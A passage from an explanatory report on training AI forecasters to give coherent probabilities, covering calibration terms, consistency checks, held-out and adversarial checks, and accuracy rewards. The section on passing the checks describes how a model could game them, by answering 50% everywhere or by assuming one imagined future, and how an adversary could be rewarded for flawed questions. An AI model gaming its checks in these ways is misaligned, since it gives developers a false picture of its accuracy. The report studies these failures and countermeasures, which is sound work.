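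Adding a calibration term, which ties the model's probabilities to known answers, fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task. On its own, the term also reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, so it accounts for some of the gain in coherence. The improvement across question formats came from the trader. In another experiment, the trader was a model that learned to find profitable bets itself. The gains in that experiment carried over only partly to the 7-billion-parameter model.

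That larger model also showed the method's most serious weakness. Its incoherence was close to zero, but it was almost completely certain about most statements. Dragonevskiy concludes that part of the model's apparent coherence is misplaced confidence, and says the training does nothing to stop models from stating false facts.

These results suggest that training a model to be coherent does not always make it more accurate. The theorem on coherent forecasts guarantees a better score only for the nearest coherent forecasts. Training can produce other coherent forecasts, such as 50% for every statement, which may be far from the nearest ones and much less accurate.

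#### Training on outcomes

Training for accuracy alone also seems to improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues that used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a forecaster on the outcomes of events. The forecaster's arbitrage violations fell on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, although the training did not target consistency. Without an incoherence penalty, the reasoning method also reduced sum violations by 52% and reversals by 37%.

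Forecasts that are all close to the true probabilities must be nearly coherent, because the true probabilities are exactly coherent. But perfectly coherent forecasts can still be far from the true probabilities.

Paleka and colleagues suggest, but did not test, training a model to imitate the output of an ArbitrageForecaster built around it. The improved model would then become the basis for a new ArbitrageForecaster, and the process would repeat, much as the game program AlphaZero learned from its own search. This would replace millions of calls per forecast with a long training run, but the model would also learn the adjustment's faults, including the loss of accuracy from the negation version.

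### Passing the checks without knowing more

Once a developer trains a model on consistency checks, a good score may only show that the model has learned to pass them. Answering 50% to every question passes every check except But, Cond and CondCond. A model can pass all ten by treating one possible future as certain. For example, in that future the mayor wins, unemployment falls and nobody lands on Mars. The model gives 100% to every event in that future and 0% to everything else, and works out combined questions by logic. Its answers fit a probability distribution that puts all its weight on one outcome, so no Dutch book exists. But if 30% of its answers are wrong, its Brier score is 0.30, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by answering 50% to everything.

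Paleka and colleagues expect it to be hard for a model to pass many different checks without a consistent picture of the world. But a model whose forecasts all assume one imagined future has a consistent picture that is wrong, so adding checks makes crude tricks harder without making the forecasts accurate. To limit computation, the researchers suggest choosing a few checks at random for each training question.

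#### Held-out and adversarial checks

A developer can leave some types of check out of training and use them only for testing. If negation violations fall while Cond violations double, as happened with ArbitrageForecaster, the model has not become more coherent in general. The held-out checks should be of a different type from those in training, because new negation questions would not have revealed the increase in Cond violations.

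Paleka and colleagues also propose an adversary, a second model that writes checks the forecaster is likely to fail. This makes it harder for the forecaster to learn a fixed set of patterns. Searching for failures can be much more efficient than testing random cases, as Fluri and colleagues found with chess. They tested a version of Leela Chess Zero that searched 1,600 positions per evaluation. Rotating or reflecting the board changed its rating by more than 0.75 for 0.01% of random boards. A search program that repeatedly varied the worst boards it had found raised this share to 0.09%. It found fewer small discrepancies than random sampling did, because it concentrated on the large ones.

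With forecasting questions, an adversary could succeed by writing bad questions. If its reward depends only on the size of the violation, a "negation" with the wrong deadline is rewarded as much as a real contradiction, and the forecaster would then learn to give wrong answers to questions it had interpreted correctly. Each check needs to be verified before it counts, preferably by a person or by a model whose reward doesn't depend on the result. Events built from known cases, as in Andrews's proposal, avoid the problem because their logical relations are fixed in advance.

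#### Rewarding accuracy at the same time

Rewarding accuracy counters both tricks directly, because constant 50% forecasts and confident but made-up forecasts both score badly on resolved questions. Dragonevskiy's calibration term and the Brier score in the reasoning method both serve this purpose. The reasoning method also penalizes each move away from GPT-5.1's forecasts, which further discourages a model from changing every answer to 50%.

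The accuracy reward can only use questions with known outcomes, so training on events in the 2040s would have to rely on the consistency penalty and on whatever the model learns from questions that resolve sooner. The reasoning method had a mild version of this problem, because its accuracy reward covered only the original questions. Forecasts on the negated questions still improved by 20%, but the probabilities of a question and its negation must sum to 1, and a forecast for 2040 has no such link to any question that has already resolved.
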